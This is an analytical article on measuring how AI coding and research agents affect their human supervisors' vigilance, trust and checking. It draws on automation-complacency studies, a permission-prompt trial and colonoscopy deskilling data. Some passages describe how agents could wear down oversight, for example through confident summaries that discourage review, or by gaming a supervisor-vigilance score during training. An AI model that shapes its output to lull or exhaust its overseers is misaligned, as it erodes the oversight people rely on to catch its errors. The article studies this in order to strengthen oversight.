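# Scoring AI agents on how they change their human supervisor's vigilance

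## What it means to score an agent's effect on its supervisor

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with limited direction from a person. Firms use agents to fix software, answer customers and run research experiments. The person answerable for the result, where there is one, as there usually is, is the agent's supervisor, or "overseer" in much of the literature. Supervisors approve the agent's actions, monitor them as they happen or review the work afterwards. Developers evaluate agents mainly by how many tasks they complete. An evaluation could also measure how an agent affects its supervisor, particularly whether the supervisor keeps noticing mistakes.

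Suppose a firm tries two coding agents for a week each, under two equally skilled supervisors. Each agent gets 80 tasks in 100 right and makes one error in each of the other 20. By the end of the week, agent A's supervisor still catches 16 of every 20 errors, while agent B's catches 8. Perhaps B asked permission for every trivial command until its supervisor stopped reading the requests, or perhaps its summaries sounded so confident that opening the files seemed pointless. A score based only on tasks would give both agents 80%. But B's supervisor catches half as many errors as A's, so three times as many take effect, 12 per 100 tasks instead of 4.

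### Vigilance, trust, reliance and checking

Vigilance is the supervisor's readiness and ability to notice that something is wrong. It shows in the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor stops. A reviewer who stops six of every ten faulty changes in the morning but only three of every ten by late afternoon has lost vigilance, even if the reviewer still opens the same number of files and has the same opinion of the agent.

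Trust is the supervisor's belief about how reliable the agent is. It can drop while vigilance is unchanged, for example when a supervisor reads that the same agent wiped another company's database. Trust can also move in the opposite direction to the system's actual quality. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents on labour-market work, cites research by Honeycutt and colleagues in which letting people give feedback to a system could lower their trust in it even as its accuracy improved.

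Reliance means acting on the agent's output, whatever one believes about it. It can increase when trust does not. For example, a supervisor who thinks the agent is wrong one time in five might still accept its change because a release is due within minutes.

Checking is any act of verification that an observer could record, such as reading a change, running a test, opening a cited source, or asking the agent a question. If a manager orders reviewers to open every changed file, the amount of checking may double even if the reviewers scroll through the files without reading them and catch no more errors than before.

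So neither a questionnaire about trust nor a log of opened files can replace a catch rate, though both are much easier to collect.

### What evaluations of agents count today

The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a good example of current practice because it covers agents doing real work under the supervision of the company's own researchers. Its headline figure is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23% in March to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers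 may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone.

If an agent completes 46% of tasks on its own, the other 54% either needed a person's help or failed. How much harm those tasks do depends on whether the researcher noticed the problem, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came closer to measuring the supervisor. It used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions had succeeded, and it also counted human interventions. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. But a fall in this count would be ambiguous, because the agent may need less correction or the researcher may have stopped seeing what needs correcting.

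The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers supervise 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. That is about 46 hours of agent activity per researcher each day. Some of it must be waiting, which needs no review. But a researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but following all of it would have to read at nearly six times the speed at which it happened.

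Public benchmarks usually leave out the supervisor by design. One influential measure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that an agent working alone can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human professional would need.

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, tried to establish how general the pattern is. They screened 138 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, kept 84, and recorded for each which kinds of metric it used:

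| Kind of metric | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|
| Technical (task success, accuracy, speed) | 83% |
| Safety and governance (robustness, compliance, explainability) | 53% |
| Human-centred (trust, usability, collaboration, fit with the workflow) | 30% |
| Economic (return on investment, cost savings) | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any measurement over a longer period | 5% |

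The 30% for human-centred metrics probably overstates how much the field measures vigilance, since a paper that asked users whether the agent was pleasant to use would count towards it. Only 18% of the human-centred metrics came from validated instruments, whereas 72% of the technical ones referred to formal benchmarks. The review also misses whatever companies keep private and stops in April 2025. Its figures are inconsistent, since human-centred metrics appear in 34% of one group and 57% of the other when it separates academic from industry papers, and both are above the overall 30%. The broad ordering is more believable than any single percentage.

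Some researchers have started to score more than an agent's final answer. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) propose a compliance score, the share of required steps that the agent carried out, such as consulting a source instead of answering from memory. On one of their test questions, an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 out of 100 for compliance but got the answer wrong, while one built on GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. Following the required steps and answering correctly are evidently different qualities. Both are still qualities of the agent, and a judge model can assess them from the agent's log with no supervisor present.

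### Evaluating people and agents together

A separate argument is that evaluations should test a person and an AI system together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue, partly on economic grounds, that benchmarks direct research, and that benchmarks without people direct it towards replacing people. They add that joint tests let evaluators measure helpfulness and interpretability directly. Adoption has been slow, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which hosts the project, lists its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

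Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* and give more detail on what to measure. They list outcomes for the person, such as learning, mental effort and appropriate reliance on the AI, alongside the quality of the team's output. When the AI decides and a human supervises, they would prioritize the error-detection rate and sustained attention. They also cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that making a model as accurate as possible on its own can lower the team's performance, because people find the more complex model harder to predict. That result is a strong reason to doubt that scoring agents only on their tasks will ensure good supervision.

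The obvious objection is that recruiting people is slow, so a benchmark that needs them cannot run on every new version of a model. Kulveit and colleagues answer with three tiers of testing: cheap tests of the AI alone for screening, simulated users for quick iteration, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated users built from language models probably underrepresent cognitive biases and fatigue. This limitation is manageable in most team evaluations, but it comes close to ruling out simulated users for evaluating vigilance, because fatigue and bias are a large part of what the test is meant to detect.

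Even a team evaluation with real people can miss a change in the supervisor if it reports only what the team produced. For example, one team's agent might get 98 of 100 tasks right while its supervisor catches neither error. Another team's agent might get 94 right while its supervisor catches and repairs four of the six errors. Both teams deliver 98 correct results. If each agent then makes 20 errors on 100 unfamiliar tasks and the catch rates hold, the first team will deliver 80 correct results and the second about 93. The joint scores were accurate for the first batch but did not predict this difference.

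### The proposal, and three uses for it

The proposal is to treat the supervisor's condition as an outcome in its own right. An evaluation would report the task result together with the difference in the supervisor's vigilance, trust and checking between working with this agent and working in a reference condition. In symbols, let *T* be the agent's task result, *V* the supervisor's catch rate, *U* the supervisor's estimate of how often the agent is right, and *C* the share of outputs that the supervisor checks in some observable way. For agent B and reference condition R, the report contains four entries:

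*T*(B), *V*(B) − *V*(R), *U*(B) − *U*(R), *C*(B) − *C*(R)

In the example of the two coding agents, a week with agent A is the reference. B's task result is 80%, and its vigilance entry is 40% − 80%, a loss of 40 points. If B's supervisor believes B is right 95% of the time and checks 35% of its changes, while A's supervisor believes A is right 80% of the time and checks 70%, the trust entry is +15 points and the checking entry is −35 points. The proposal does not depend on whether the four entries are combined into a single number.

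Two details affect what the entries mean, and the first is whether a rise or a fall counts as good. A fall in vigilance is bad almost by definition, provided the evaluator also records false alarms, the sound outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. Otherwise, a supervisor who rejected everything would look perfect. A change in trust or checking can be good or bad, depending on how reliable the agent is. Checking an agent less may be sensible if it has become more reliable, and B's extra 15 points of trust are a fault only because B is right 80% of the time.

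The score also depends on the reference condition, which is what the agent's effect is compared against. Comparing an agent with a rival or with its own previous version helps a buyer or developer choose between them, but if both reduce their supervisors' vigilance equally, the difference is zero. A comparison with people who use no agent would reveal that shared effect. But people working without an agent have no agent errors to catch, so this comparison needs a common test, such as having everyone review the same set of faulty code changes. Comparing a supervisor's fifth day with the first is easiest, but it mixes the agent's influence with practice, boredom and whatever else happened that week.

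An organisation could use the difference in three ways, each with very different requirements for the measure. The mildest is reporting, where the developer publishes the entries next to the completion rate and leaves readers to judge. A noisy measure is tolerable for this purpose as long as readers can see how noisy it is.

Making the difference a condition of release is more demanding, because somebody must set a threshold and a wrong reading has consequences. Small samples make wrong readings likely. If a supervisor's true catch rate is 80%, the rate measured over 20 errors will typically be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone. Enforcing a rule against releasing any agent that lowers the catch rate by ten points would therefore require many supervisors, or many errors per supervisor, to distinguish a harmful agent's effect from chance.

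The third use is training, in which the developer rewards the agent for a favourable difference. A signal that was adequate for reporting may fail here, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the number, even if it leaves the supervisor no more watchful. For instance, an agent might make its mistakes easier to spot. Kulveit and colleagues make the general point that one needs to know that a signal taken from activity logs measures what it is supposed to measure before optimising against it.

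### Why supervising might wear down the supervisor

Scoring an agent's effect on its supervisor is worthwhile only if supervisors' vigilance depends on what they work with. The classic reason to think it does comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice. According to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a person taking over needs time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and then has to act with skills that have deteriorated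 through disuse.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe several ways this happens. The supervisor, who is usually also the user and has their own goal to pursue, must approve one request after another, and approval fatigue reduces their attention to each one. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the supervisor falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, the supervisor also gets less practice in the skills needed to review it.

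Unlike the automation in Bainbridge's control rooms, AI agents are commonly trained on human feedback. A tired supervisor approves quickly, and if the developer counts those approvals as successes, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next supervisor even less attentive. The supervisor's state may therefore already be shaping agents, whether or not anyone measures it.

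The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. It relies on research into older automation, chatbots and essay writing, and on early studies and first-hand accounts from programmers. To the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which means following a plan as it unfolds. This difference is a fair reason to distrust the comparison, but it does not establish that catch rates fall, by how much, or for how long.

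The length of a trial matters because the thesis covers both approval fatigue and loss of skill, which develop at different speeds. Fatigue can build up within an afternoon, and a break may cure it. Loss of skill would take months and could outlast the agent that caused it. A one-hour trial could detect the fatigue but would miss the loss of skill. In the review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, only one paper in twenty measured anything over a longer period.

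## Why people stop watching reliable automation

Psychologists were studying lapses of attention in people using machines decades before AI agents existed. Their participants watched dials, flew simulators, drove cars and examined patients, and the results suggest four reasons a capable person can miss faults. Attention declines during a long watch. When a machine behaves the same way for long enough, its supervisor learns that checking it is rarely worthwhile. The supervisor then turns the freed attention to other work, and starts to rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence independently.

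### Attention over a long watch

The oldest of these findings comes from Mackworth's research during the Second World War into why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes a task with no automation, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched it for two hours and reported each double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that, although the jumps were no harder to see. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

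A supervisor who catches fewer errors in the second hour might have done so with any agent, or with none, which makes it harder to evaluate a particular agent's effect. The reference condition therefore has to last as long as the session with the agent.

### Steady reliability and competing work

Mackworth's participants had no other task and no automated system to judge. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh added both in a 1993 experiment that became the standard demonstration of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail.

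Twenty-four adults did three tasks at a simulated cockpit. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges for faults. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring. Sixteen faults appeared in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't, the fault disappeared with no sign that they had missed it.

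For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, with the computer catching 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the participants and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Both groups therefore had the same number of faults left to catch on average.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the group with the alternating computer was catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The averages in the 1993 paper were about 82% for the alternating group and 33% for the constant group. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group improved but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

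In the same experiment, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose computer missed seven faults in every sixteen were apparently about as inattentive as people whose computer missed two. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that the consistency of a computer's reliability matters as well as its level. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and each similar encounter confirms that view.

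Participants neglected the gauges only when they had other work to do. When they had only the gauges to watch, Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected faults very efficiently and that the pattern of reliability made no difference. The instructions probably contributed to the neglect, some of which may have been obedience. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, but also warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Whether the neglect was a mistake depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

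A companion experiment in the 1992 report shows that participants shifted their attention from the automated task to the ones they still did themselves. Software took over one of their three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly wrong. Participants later reported only 50% of these irregularities when the software was tracking, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. They did better at some of the remaining tasks. For example, their tracking improved when the software handled the gauges or the fuel. This benefit shrank with practice. Participants showed no lasting loss of skill when they took a task back, though ten minutes is little time for a skill to fade.

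These results matter for testing an agent's supervisors. Complacency did not appear when people had nothing else to do, which is the situation of a participant who reviews one agent's output in a quiet room. The researchers at OpenAI who run four or more agents at once are much closer to the condition where it appeared. More encouragingly, agents succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others, and that unevenness could keep supervisors alert, as the computer's alternating reliability did, provided they find out when the agent fails.

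### Following the aid instead of the evidence

Automation bias is the use of an automated system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not announce it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied this bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people who had a computerised aid with people who had none.

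*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

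| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | about 6, by subtraction |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The catch rate fell from 97% to 59% when the aid failed to flag an event. Students without the aid handled these events better than the ordinary ones, so the events were not especially difficult. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Only one of these students never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

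Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got five more right than those without it, although they did worse on the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper summarises only the second result, as people without the aid outperforming people with it. An evaluation that counted only correct responses would favour the aid, and for an aid this reliable that choice might be sound. But the advantage would disappear once the aid was silent or wrong on about a fifth of events, instead of 12%, assuming each group's accuracy on each type of event stayed the same.

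The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they would have looked too sceptical on a questionnaire. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omissions (a correlation of 0.44) and more commissions (0.66), although a correlation among 39 people cannot establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

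The students with the aid were no better at tracking than those without it and found the session no easier, which fits badly with the idea that freed attention goes to other work. They may simply have looked at the gauges less and done nothing in particular with the time.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither type of error changed significantly when students worked in pairs, saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction, or were told that they must verify instructions. When the experimenters explained automation bias beforehand, students followed 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on omissions, where the automation is silent and even a forewarned person has nothing to be suspicious of.

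### How attention connects the two

Researchers first studied complacency in people monitoring automated systems and automation bias in people taking advice from them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap and that attention explains much of both. In its model, a person's attitudes, the system's reliability and the pressure of other tasks determine how likely that person is to become complacent. A complacent supervisor checks less of the underlying information or processes it less carefully. Because the system is usually right, this usually does no harm, and each uneventful shift strengthens the habit, though a noticeable failure can weaken it.

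The model also covers people who do check the automation. Some participants in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed followed a wrong recommendation even after opening the display that contradicted it. They had looked at the evidence without really processing it, so more checking of the same kind would not have helped.

If supervisors take in too little evidence, showing them the system's reasoning might help. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory (*Agent Reasoning Transparency*, 2017). Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning reduced complacent behaviour. But additional information that made the situation ambiguous increased complacent behaviour, and participants'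 trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the proposed route, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect. Developers therefore cannot assume that supervisors will be more watchful when an agent explains more.

### Effects over weeks and months

All of these experiments ended within hours. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed twenty volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. The research came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which now also rates the safeguards that keep drivers attentive. The researchers lent each volunteer a car. Ten drove cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The other ten drove cars that also had a system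 that steers to keep the car in its lane. The researchers recorded signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

At first, the drivers showed about as much disengagement with automation as without it. By the end of the month, those using the steering system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. A test during their first days would have detected almost none of this.

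The trial measured behaviour, not the ability to notice hazards, so it is evidence about checking more than vigilance. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, presumably on easier stretches of road, which would exaggerate the contrast with manual driving. The growth over the month is harder to explain by that choice, although the sample was small, at ten drivers per car.

Detecting a loss of skill requires measuring how people perform when the automation is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after its introduction at four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. For a trial, the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on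 others, so examinations without AI were available from both the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to a real change in behaviour, because it appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

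The before-and-after comparison had no group of endoscopists who went without the software throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. The trial's random assignment began only when the software arrived, so it did not make the earlier and later patients alike. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but they were also more often male, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

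Workload may be a bigger problem. The study includes 795 examinations from before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 from after. The second figure counts examinations done with AI but leaves out the first 100 at each centre. If the endoscopists were that much busier, tiredness or haste could have lowered their detection rate without any loss of skill. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for preventing cancer, per examination as before.

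Other colonoscopy studies have had mixed results. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. AI may even improve beginners' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection later performed better in their own examinations, but the study was retrospective and covered only six people. The Polish result is too weak a basis for assuming that skill will be lost, but it is a good reason to test for it. A firm could run a stronger test by giving an agent to only some of its reviewers and having both groups review the same work without it every few months.

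### Do experts show the effect?

Many of the classic experiments used students, who had no career at stake and no experience of the job. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes, used crowdworkers. It asked 2,784 people in the United States to judge greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and put errors into some of them. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

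Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Having to type a correction led people to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to type anything, and a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy. So the extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. If only the catch rate had been recorded, this reluctance would have looked like a reduced ability to spot errors.

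Neither the bonus nor the three early errors had a meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short. The average times per table imply that it took about nine minutes, and the cockpit groups of 1993 did not differ in their first ten minutes either. So although early errors might be expected to put people on guard, their lack of effect here may not contradict the idea that people learn from a system's behaviour how closely to watch it. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they cannot say how many errors the suggestions caused.

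The best predictor of performance was participants' existing opinion of AI, which 1,230 of them had given in a survey a week earlier. Those with favourable views let more wrong figures through and were less accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something correlated with them may explain the difference.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that the choice of participants explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. Of the studies they collected, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the positive studies recruited workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, who had no stake in the decisions and earned more by finishing quickly. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them a task unlike their own work. Three gave experts the sort of task they normally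 do, and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that did not find the bias also gave experts their usual sort of task.

The pattern is plausible, but the tally is a weak test of it. The list of nine positive studies includes one twice, and the breakdown adds up to ten. The studies also differ in their tasks, not only their participants. Most of the positive ones asked people to predict an uncertain outcome, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that the difficulty of such predictions can increase reliance on AI. Counting results also doesn't distinguish a study that ruled out a large effect from one that was too small to detect it.

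There is also good evidence that experts show the bias in their own work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 46%. Skitka mentions a companion simulation in which pilots in two-person crews also showed the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices.

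Experts may be better at catching an AI's wrong suggestions than at noticing its omissions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinicians labelled medical notes with help from a model. They were generally good at judging when to rely on it, but they took less initiative in adding their own labels when the system filled in its suggestions beforehand. Similarly, a programmer reviewing an agent's change might correct a faulty line but overlook a missing security check.

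These studies suggest that expertise and a real stake in the result reduce the bias but do not remove it. The size of the loss therefore depends on who takes part, and a figure from crowdworkers may overstate the loss in a firm. Tests with crowdworkers might still show which of two agents does more damage, but only if professionals would rank the same way on the two agents, and that needs testing. For a decision about release, participants should supervise this sort of work for a living. They should review material from their own field for well over ten minutes while also handling other work.

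A developer's own staff meet most of these requirements, but they may be unusually lenient. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate automated systems. Leniency may be common among volunteers too, since the participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like those with favourable views. An evaluator should therefore measure attitudes before the trial and balance them between the groups. Otherwise, an agent may appear to make its supervisors less vigilant only because its group was more trusting from the start. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting participants' knowledge of the field, of data analysis and of AI, using indicators such as years of experience as well as self-ratings.

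Experts are expensive, and a trial with a dozen of them will be imprecise. Having each expert work with both agents, in random order, removes the differences between people from the comparison. But habits formed with the first agent can persist with the second. If complacency takes weeks to develop, as it did in the drivers, it may not fade during a short break between agents.

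## How people check the work of AI agents

A programmer who supervises a coding agent has several chances to stop a mistake. The agent may present a plan for approval before it starts. While it works, it may ask permission for single actions, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction that can delete files, install software or send data to another computer). The programmer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Finally, the programmer reviews the finished change, usually on a screen that shows which lines the agent added and removed.

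Reviewers can catch different mistakes at different stages of an agent's work. Misunderstandings of the request take the least effort to correct when a reviewer notices them in the plan, while a faulty line of code may be visible only in the finished change. A command that wipes a database does its damage before there is a finished change to review, and it may leave no trace in the code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected the changed lines. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer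 had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Reading everything an agent produces is often impractical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. In the survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Supervisors therefore have to choose what to examine, and they can be careful at one point and careless at another. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

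### Approving commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, required most users to make many small decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default under which the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeatedly clicking "approve" leads to approval fatigue over time.

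Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

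Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. With so many testers, chance alone would move the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way. The 5% is less certain because Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command that late.

Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. The later drop might come from tiredness or from learning that the prompts are nearly always harmless. A break should relieve tiredness but would probably not undo that learning.

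Testers who had seen more prompts had presumably also worked longer, so the trial does not show that an agent that asked less often would have kept them alert. Mackworth's participants became less attentive without any prompts. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

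Anthropic also does not report the false alarm rate, which is how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, those who refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session were barely distinguishing them from safe ones.

Approving a destructive command in a test environment is a smaller mistake than approving it on one's own computer, and some testers may have reasonably judged that nothing there mattered. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but it is unclear which influence was stronger. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is also unclear whether a seventh of the testers would catch almost every such command or all of them would catch about one in seven. A firm could improve its results by choosing better reviewers in the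 first case, but not in the second.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the trial when announcing that an automated check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace manual approval by default for many subscribers. Software blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying before publication that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic's interest doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to come from small design choices. But the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

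The larger limitation for scoring an agent's effect on its supervisor is that the trial had no reference condition. All the testers faced the same style of prompting, and no group used another agent or saw fewer prompts. The trial therefore provides a catch rate but doesn't show how much this agent changed it.

Anthropic's usage data are consistent with inattention, though they are weaker evidence than the trial. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are safe, and a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. It is more informative that users reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the figure still suggests that they don't generally approve whatever the agent proposes. Users see plans less often than commands, and they already have views about what the agent should build.

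Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run in a language such as Python, which allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes commands that skip the prompt, so it understates how much goes through without review.

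### Reviewing the finished work

A supervisor reviewing a finished change has more information than someone looking at a single command. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI to learn how well people use that information. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, but others realised it only afterwards. One started checking properly again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees also described long exchanges in which they kept typing "yes", "no" or "fix this" without thinking about the content.

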